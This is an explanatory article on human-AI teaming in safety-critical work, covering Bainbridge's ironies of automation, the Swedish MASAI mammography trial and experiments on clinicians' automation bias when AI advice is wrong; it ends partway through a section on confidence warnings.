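# Human-AI teaming in medicine, driving, aviation, the military and search and rescue

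## What human-AI teaming is and why critical work makes it hard

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system that depend on each other to finish a shared task. Examples may include a radiologist and a program that marks possible tumours on scans, a pilot and flight software, or a rescue crew and a search drone. The idea comes from research on human crews, which goes back to studies of military teams in the 1950s and 1960s. People who apply it to machines usually hope the team will do better than the people or the AI would alone. This is hardest to achieve in critical work, where a mistake can kill, time is short and outcomes are often irreversible.

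### Team, tool or full automation

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on AI in military command, counts an AI system as part of a team only if it does part of the work with some independence, and if its part and the person's part affect each other. The report gives the example of an infantry soldier who relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map. The soldier and this equipment are not a team, because none of it adjusts to what the soldier does or takes on a share of the mission.

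Under full automation, the system does the whole task without human involvement. Space hardware comes close to this for one function when it detects certain conditions on board and enters "safe mode" by itself. The committee judges autonomy function by function because the same machine can do one job alone and depend on people for the next.

Researchers disagree about whether "team" is the right word. The committee describes the objection of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who doubts that designers can build the perfect teammate that the word implies and expects users to be misled and disappointed. He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", names that make clear that the machine serves a person who stays in control.

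The committee concedes that current systems fall well short of being effective teammates, but it defends the word "teammate" as a design goal. Engineers who think of the machine as a teammate have to ask what it should communicate, when it should back a person up and how it should adapt when the task changes. These questions become more pressing as machines become more capable. The committee also denies that members of a team must be equals. Armed forces have long worked with animals, and a search dog can be useful without searching the way a person does.

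In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) write that people who work together have a mostly unspoken agreement to align their goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before they drop out. They wrote that no machine of the time or on the horizon could enter fully into that agreement, and that a future one might be a team member only in the way a young child or a novice is. Machines have since become far better at conversation, but giving notice before failure is a separate ability and is more important for safety.

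Researchers have not settled what counts as human-AI teaming either. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, found no single term in general use for people working with AI. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers by how the participants worked together. In the largest group, 18 experiments, an AI system gave a recommendation and one person made the final decision. In others, three or more members with different roles worked at once, or a person and a program played the same role in a video game. Requiring that people see the machine as a teammate and that it bring abilities of its own would exclude 25 of the 54 experiments (46%). A finding about shared leadership in a football-like car game may therefore have little bearing on a radiologist with a second opinion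 on the screen. Winning a game was also the most common goal across the experiments, which makes them a weak basis for conclusions about ambulances or cockpits.

Shneiderman has the better case on what to tell users, because the committee's argument doesn't depend on drivers or nurses hearing the word "teammate". The committee's sense of the word is useful for analysis because it directs attention to how person and machine depend on each other, and a machine that performs well alone can still fail when it works with a person.

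### Who acts and who approves

Teams divide the work in several ways, depending on who can set something in motion.

- The machine advises and the person acts. This is decision support: a program marks a possible tumour on an MRI image and the radiologist decides what it is.
- The machine acts after approval, with a human in the loop: a drone proposes a new search area and does not fly there until its operator confirms.
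- The machine acts under supervision, with a human on the loop: a car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible, an arrangement called partial driving automation (SAE Level 2).
- The machine asks a person for help: a robot that cannot classify what lies ahead sends its operator the question "Are these rocks?"

The robot comes from a 2001 thesis by Terrence Fong, which was a starting point for *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014). The robot could also ask the operator whether it could drive through. If the operator didn't answer in time, it decided and acted on its own.

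These labels describe a person's authority over a system, but that authority is of little use without the means to exercise it. A NATO working group, cited by the National Academies committee, held that people have meaningful control only if they are free to choose, can affect what the system does, have time to do so, understand the situation well enough and can predict the system's behaviour. An operator who has two seconds to press an approval button is formally in the loop but meets almost none of these conditions.

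The division of work can also change over time. In adaptive automation, the system changes how much it does, while in adaptable automation, the person makes that change. Studies comparing the two mostly favour letting the person choose, who can then prepare for the change. However, the National Academies committee notes that there is little research on this and that a busy operator may have no attention left for choosing.

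### Awareness, trust and handover

Anyone who supervises or approves an AI's work needs situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. These three levels come from Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies committee adopts. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 US ambulance clinicians, illustrates how each level can fail in an emergency. A paramedic absorbed in a procedure may not notice that a patient's vital signs are getting worse. Another may see every reading but not grasp that together they point to an imminent cardiac arrest. A third may understand the patient's state but not foresee that conditions at the scene will complicate transport.

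AI can weaken all three. Drawing on earlier research, Hou and colleagues explain that people who only monitor a system detect its failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves, that opaque output is hard to interpret, and that step-by-step recommendations can replace a person's own sense of what will happen next. These are reasoned expectations for ambulance work, where AI is still rare and the interviews recorded clinicians' concerns about it. Hou and colleagues also describe a hazard for human crews that applies easily to human-AI teams. Two members can see the same cues, understand the situation differently and discover the difference only when their actions clash.

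How closely a person checks a machine depends on trust, which can be too high or too low. Over-reliance means trusting a system more than its performance warrants, and disuse means ignoring or switching off a system that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley drew this distinction in 1997, calling over-reliance "misuse", and *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) reports that research has often found both. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

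Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence, is one cause of over-reliance, and experimenters have measured it in doctors. People can also rely too heavily on a machine when it gives no output, for example by taking the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well. According to studies that Hou and colleagues cite, people rely more on AI suggestions when they have had little time to look at the case first, and follow them less blindly when they have time to think afterwards.

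The remedy for both errors is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. High trust can be well calibrated, as with an analogue watch, which people trust because it shows the time and isn't claimed to do anything else. The National Academies committee proposes a related measure called the over-promise rate, which is the number of situations in which a system falls short of expectations divided by the number of relevant situations in which it takes part. Better engineering and more modest descriptions of the product both lower the rate. The measure is still a proposal, and because it is an average, users could not rely on it to identify the cases in which the system will fall short.

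Trust is tested at the handover, when a task passes from machine to person or back. Klein and colleagues describe an aircraft whose wings are icing up unevenly. The autopilot compensates invisibly until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over late and unprepared, and the aircraft may lurch. A transfer in the other direction can save lives. US fighter jets carry a system that takes control from the pilot when a collision with the ground is imminent. The National Academies committee credits the system with several rescues but adds that it may also make pilots complacent.

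### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of why handovers go badly is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). It is about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The machine does the routine work, while the operator has to watch it and take over when it fails.

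Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has only been watching may have become a beginner again, a loss known as deskilling. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skill of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have it. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than average from an operator who is out of practice.

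The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand used to come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once doesn't have that time and decides on minimal information.

People also have trouble keeping watch. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

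Bainbridge calls checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator. Plant owners install a computer because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, then ask the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis even for that. The most successful systems, which seldom need a person, may therefore need the largest investment in operator training.

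Her five-page paper rests on scattered studies, but later experiments support its core argument. The National Academies committee cites the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when all goes well but causes worse trouble when it fails. Less automation is not always safer, though. In a study Bainbridge reports, people controlled a single thing better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. She suggested letting operators run the process themselves for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice. The committee found later evidence that periods of manual work keep people more engaged and help them retain their skills.

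### What a workable partner has to offer

Training addresses the human half of Bainbridge's problem. Other researchers have drawn up requirements for the machine. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two: users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and must be able to redirect it fluently when they see a need. Johnson and colleagues count three, each of which applies to the people as well:

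- Observability means that the others can see a member's relevant status and what it knows about the task. The autopilot that hides the effect of icing fails here.
- Predictability means that a member's actions are regular enough for others to rely on when they plan their own. Klein and colleagues point out a tension: a machine that adapts to its user may become harder to predict.
- Directability means that a member can steer what another does, by a command or by something as slight as a warning.

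Johnson and colleagues aim for only as much of each as the shared task needs, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. Alarms, for example, are hard to get right. Klein and colleagues observe that a fixed threshold tends to trigger them too early, so that the machine interrupts constantly, or too late to be useful. A clear display helps only a person who is already looking at it. The National Academies committee adds that an explanation that satisfies a computer scientist afterwards does not replace the understanding that someone making a life-and-death decision needs at the time.

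The committee doubts the common assumption that a human-AI team will outperform its members. It judges that this will happen only if people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time.

### How critical work magnifies small mismatches

Bach and colleagues define safety-critical industries as those in which a failure may kill or seriously injure people, or seriously damage the environment or property. In most other settings, a poor fit between person and machine is a nuisance. In one experiment in Hughes and Habli's set, participants were asked to correct an AI system's estimate of a house price, and a participant who trusted it too much lost nothing important. When harm is irreversible, the person's check may be the last one before the damage. People also lose the usual way of learning how far to trust a machine,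 which is to see it fail and adjust.

An AI system that would work very well in an office can fail in critical work because there is less time to wait for its output. The National Academies committee suggests dividing the time a system needs to resolve its uncertainty about a situation by the time available for the decision. The ratio should stay far below 1. If the system needs 20 seconds and the crew has 30, the ratio is 0.67 and the crew has 10 seconds left to read the output, question it, check other sources and act.

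When failures are rare, operators pay less attention and get less practice at handling them. If a system errs once in 10,000 cases and its operator handles 20 cases a day, the operator will meet an error about once in 500 working days, after learning from thousands of correct results to expect another. The National Academies committee notes that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and outside their central vision. Simulators help with faults that somebody has thought of, but as Bainbridge observed, nobody can simulate unknown faults, so training has to teach general strategies for them.

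Legal responsibility stays with a person. The National Academies committee treats it as generally accepted that a human should be in charge of the team, partly because people are legally and morally accountable for their actions. US defence policy also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A small gap in what the person knew about the machine's state can then raise the question of whether they are guilty, even if the design gave them no practical way to find out. Regulators oversee a qualified clinician and an AI medical device separately, and Hughes and Habli point out that somebody still has to work out how to oversee the two together.

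## Breast cancer screening in Sweden with AI and radiologists

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening. It compared complete screening workflows with and without AI in more than 100,000 women. With AI, radiologists found more cancers and did far less mammogram reading.

### Ordinary double reading

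Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images. In Skåne, the region where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's conclusion. The radiologists can clear the woman, recall her for further tests or send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

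Double reading takes a lot of work for a modest gain, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 women.

Two readers still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screening rounds, after a clear result. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Some develop too late to appear on the earlier mammogram, but in retrospective studies 20 to 30% of interval cancers already looked highly suspicious on it. MASAI therefore used the rate of interval cancers as its main outcome.

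### How the software sorts examinations

In the AI group, the program Transpara (version 1.7.0, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical) gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. It was calibrated to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. The score determined how many radiologists read the images. The counts below come from the first 40,000 women in the AI group, whose results Lång and colleagues analysed as a safety check.

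| Risk score | Radiologists | AI marks on the images | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 (high) | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| Highest part of 10 (9.8 and above, "10H") | Two | Yes | 490 | 136 | About 4 |

The 10H examinations, roughly the top 1%, had an extra flag. Radiologists were to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

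For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas and scored each one from 1 to 98. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists knew the overall risk score from the start but switched on the marks only at the end of their reading, so they could form their own opinion before seeing which areas the software had marked. When the software failed to produce a score, in fewer than 1% of cases, the examination went through ordinary double reading.

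The radiologists decided whom to recall, so Transpara served as decision support for the diagnosis. It also chose how many radiologists would read each woman's mammograms, and nobody had to approve that choice. A radiologist reading alone could still refer a case to a consensus meeting.

### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the double-reading group had 52,872. The women and the staff who took the images did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did. The same 16 radiologists served both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read.

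Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 29% more per woman screened. They did 44% less reading in the AI group. This saved about 970 hours if radiologists read 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume. False positives (recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer) were almost equal, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

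Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the main outcome after two years of follow-up. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The results of the two analyses look like this for 100,000 women:

| Per 100,000 women | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 637 | 496 |
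| Interval cancers | 155 | 176 |
| False positives | 1,455 | 1,447 |
| Readings by radiologists | About 115,500 | About 207,500 |

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

### Why the trial does not show a 12% reduction

The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, but the trial did not establish a decrease. Headlines such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* come from this ratio, and journalists in the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026) even wrote of "significant decreases".

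MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the reading work that AI might save. The control group had 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women, so the limit for the AI group was about 211 per 100,000.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.65 to 1.18. Multiplying it by the control group's 176 gives a range of about 114 to 208 interval cancers per 100,000 women. The upper end is just below the limit of 211, so the AI workflow passed the test. But the range also includes 176, which would mean no difference. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a confidence interval from 70 fewer to 28 more.

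The rates correspond to 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about four out of ten such trials (p = 0.41). By a standard sample-size calculation, confirming a true 12% reduction would take a trial of more than a million women. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 versus 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

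The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it doesn't by itself show that interval cancers fell. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises with every extra cancer found, including any that would never have harmed the woman.

The evidence still supports the valuable finding that radiologists did a little over half the usual reading without interval cancers rising by as much as 20%.

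### Why this division of work succeeded

The software directed radiologists' attention to the examinations where it was most useful. In the safety analysis, three quarters of the examinations had scores of 1 to 7, and they contained 6 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. The 7% with a score of 10 contained 208, so a second reader has much more to find among the high scores than the low ones. These counts leave out cancers that everyone missed, so the real difference may be smaller.

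A radiologist also read every image and could disagree with the software. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the 10H group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false positives. Hernström and colleagues credit this filtering with keeping false positives low. The setting also helped, because nobody had to take over a task halfway through, as a pilot does when an autopilot disengages, and a radiologist in doubt could ask for a consensus meeting.

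Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores in order to influence their readings. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. In other designs, radiologists do not see the AI results until the consensus meeting, to prevent automation bias. The steady rate of false positives suggests that showing the scores did not cause more false alarms. The effect on missed cancers is harder to isolate, since the scores, the marks and the number of readers all changed together.

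This influence could become harmful as trust grows. Lång and colleagues warn that good results may themselves lead to over-reliance. The advantage in detection rose from 20% in the safety analysis to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more. A radiologist who read only examinations with scores of 1 to 7 would see one detectable cancer in about 100 hours, and Bainbridge's warnings about monitoring suggest that it would be hard to stay vigilant. The trial recruited for 20 months, so it cannot show how carefully radiologists will read such images after ten years.

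MASAI compared whole workflows, so its results include any effect the software had on the radiologists' behaviour, which a test of the software alone would have missed. Older programs that marked suspicious areas show why this matters. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose by 34% after clinics introduced such a program, with no matching rise in invasive cancers. These programs also increased false positives, and their use in screening ultimately could not be justified. However, MASAI's comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the sorting, the scores or the marks.

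### Overdiagnosis

Detecting more cancers is not always better, because some would never have caused trouble and finding them exposes women to treatment they don't need. This is called overdiagnosis. In situ cancers are a particular concern because some never become invasive. Radiologists found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without.

Hernström and colleagues reply that most of the additional cancers were invasive (53 of 76) and that low-grade cases of the most common type of in situ cancer did not increase. About half of the increase in that type was high-grade, which is likely to become invasive. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also describes the additional detections as a benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

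The results are less conclusive than the panel suggests. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive grade (100 with AI, 67 without). Per 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 141 more cancers at screening, but only 21 fewer appeared as interval cancers. Without AI, the other 120 or so would have surfaced later or not at all. If AI mainly brings diagnosis forward, the next screening rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group. If they don't, overdiagnosis is the more likely explanation.

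### Whether the result holds elsewhere

The trial tested one AI product with one type of mammography machine in one country, as Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and those with two years or less could not read mammograms alone. Less experienced readers tend to raise more false alarms, so a clinic that relies on them might not get the same results.

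PRAIM, a German study, answers part of this objection. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists of all levels of experience and machines from five manufacturers. The software, Vara MG, worked differently from Transpara. Two radiologists still read every examination. The program tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal" and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision.

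With AI, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). The recall rate did not rise. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal, so the software and the radiologists each caught some of the other's errors.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the likely cancers in the control group. The researchers, some of whom worked for Vara, corrected for this statistically. The detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 before the correction, so more than half of the reported gain depends on it. The rise was clearest for in situ cancers (from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000), while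 the rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

A person may not need to read every image. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations that AI tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of past examinations, where a similar scheme would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Both results are calculations from existing records, and MASAI's safety result does not cover such a scheme because every woman in that trial had at least one human reader.

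Other studies also found that AI increased detection, but by different amounts. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while reading work fell by a third. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of the two radiologists with AI and found 4% more cancers. In a Korean study, where one radiologist reads each examination, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools the Korean study with the two Swedish ones but advises against using the combined figure, because the trials asked different questions.

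England is running a larger trial called EDITH. It began recruiting in November 2026 and, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

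## Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

The MASAI trial compared whole screening programmes, so it could not show how a radiologist responds when the software is wrong. To study this, experimenters give clinicians cases with known answers and insert errors into the AI's advice. The results matter to hospitals, which usually rely on a clinician to catch the AI's mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that this safeguard assumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

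### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious the images look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

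| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, a typical inexperienced radiologist rated two or three correctly and a very experienced one rated five or six. Even the very experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

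The table compares readings made with right AI suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, not to readings made without AI, so some of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that AI can mislead experienced radiologists, but not how often this happens at work.

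In a smaller study that did include unaided reading, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included many examinations that the AI got wrong. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a reason to search less.

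In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice from either a supposed AI system or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount either way. Reminding doctors that the advice comes from a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them.

### An AI that gets worse without warning

A system may also work well for months and then deteriorate, for example because of a software fault or a change in the patients it sees. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this with recordings of heart sounds. The 48 participants were 11 experienced physicians, 19 resident physicians and 18 final-year medical students.

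Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The researchers told participants the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and 0% for the last ten. During the last ten, the heart sound picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something was broken.

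The participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Anyone who always followed the AI in the last block would have scored 0%, so the participants resisted much of the bad advice. But guessing would have scored about 50%, because there were only two possible answers and half of the recordings were normal.

Half of the participants also answered before they saw the AI's recommendation, which measured how well they did alone. These unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. In the first block, participants with AI were less accurate than the AI by itself. From the second block on, their answers were less accurate than the unaided ones. They overrode the AI too often when it was good and followed it too often when it was bad.

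After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

The experiment was a laboratory task without a patient to examine, and more than a third of the participants were students, although experience made no difference to the results. Real deterioration would probably be subtler than a fall to 0% within 40 cases, and a busy clinician has less attention to spare for noticing it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should help detect it, because they can track a system's results over many patients, while a physician sees one at a time.

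### Forming a judgement first

The participants who answered before seeing the recommendation were using a remedy called cognitive forcing, which the study was testing. A doctor who has already examined the evidence and chosen an answer should find it easier to recognise bad advice. Radiologists in the MASAI trial worked in a similar way when they switched on the software's marks only at the end of their reading.

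Judging before seeing the advice did not help in the heart-sound experiment. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52.1% after seeing the advice, while those who saw the advice from the start scored 64.6%. Scores varied widely within both groups, so this is only weak evidence that judging first does harm.

The confidence ratings suggest why. Participants who judged first were less sure of their unaided answers by the third block, although these were about as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively conclude that people who disagreed with a system advertised as 96% accurate doubted themselves rather than the system. Their description of the procedure mentions no feedback after each answer, so judging first could show participants that they disagreed with the AI, but they had no obvious way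 to find out who was right.

Other research is more favourable to having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes experiments in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before making their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when the recommendation came with an explanation. The two results are compatible if judging first generally makes doctors more independent, but not when they have been told that the AI is almost never wrong.

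Judging first also takes time, because the doctor considers each case twice. Schlicker and colleagues think it might still be worthwhile as a way to preserve diagnostic skills, even if it doesn't catch more errors.

### Training in how AI fails

Another approach is to teach doctors about the weaknesses of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course included practice in critically evaluating LLM output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three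 of the six recommendations.

Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received wrong advice. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group that received some wrong advice.

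These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the error group was correct. If the correct half helped both groups equally, physicians lost about 28 points on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

The course did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice. It may have reduced the damage, but this is unknown because, as Sánchez points out, all of them had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison. Twenty hours is a small amount of time if the benefit lasts for years, but hospitals have no reason, based on this trial, to treat a certificate in AI literacy as a safeguard.

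### Explanations

If the AI gives its reasons, a doctor can check those as well as the conclusion. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, using a short description and CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw output in a different format from GPT-4, an LLM that newer models have since overtaken.

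| Format of the advice | How often the AI was right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
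| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. Spitzer and colleagues believe it helped radiologists notice the AI's mistakes, but their results support this only in part. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only an answer. When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it 94.0% of the time with a faulty explanation and 90.8% with a sound one. If they had checked the reasoning closely, the faulty explanations should have made at least some of them less willing to accept the diagnosis.

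The step-by-step advice was also right more often, which accounts for some of its advantage. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally accurate, step-by-step advice had no significant advantage. But this excluded many of the cases in which AI could make a difference, and step-by-step advice still did better after a statistical correction that used all the cases.

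The stronger finding is that radiologists who received a list of five diagnoses adopted the AI's first suggestion in most of the cases where it was wrong. They did so even though doctors are taught to consider several possibilities, which a list seems likely to encourage. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from considering anything that isn't on it.

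Explanations take time to read, and the step-by-step output averaged 189 words, about three times the length of the bare answer. After the researchers adjusted for decision time and text length, the gain from step-by-step reasoning shrank from 12.2 to 4.6 points, so longer consideration may explain part of the gain. More fundamentally, Sánchez warns that an explanation software generates after the fact may not reflect how it reached its answer. A persuasive explanation can raise a doctor's trust without making it any easier to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

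Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which diagnostic software improved accuracy if doctors saw its suggestions before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference if they saw them afterwards. Doctors who form their own judgement before seeing advice may therefore be better protected from bad advice partly because they are less open to any advice.

### Warnings about confidence

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch proposed showing users how probable each of the AI's outputs is, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported. A doctor could then look most closely at the cases where the AI's output is least certain.

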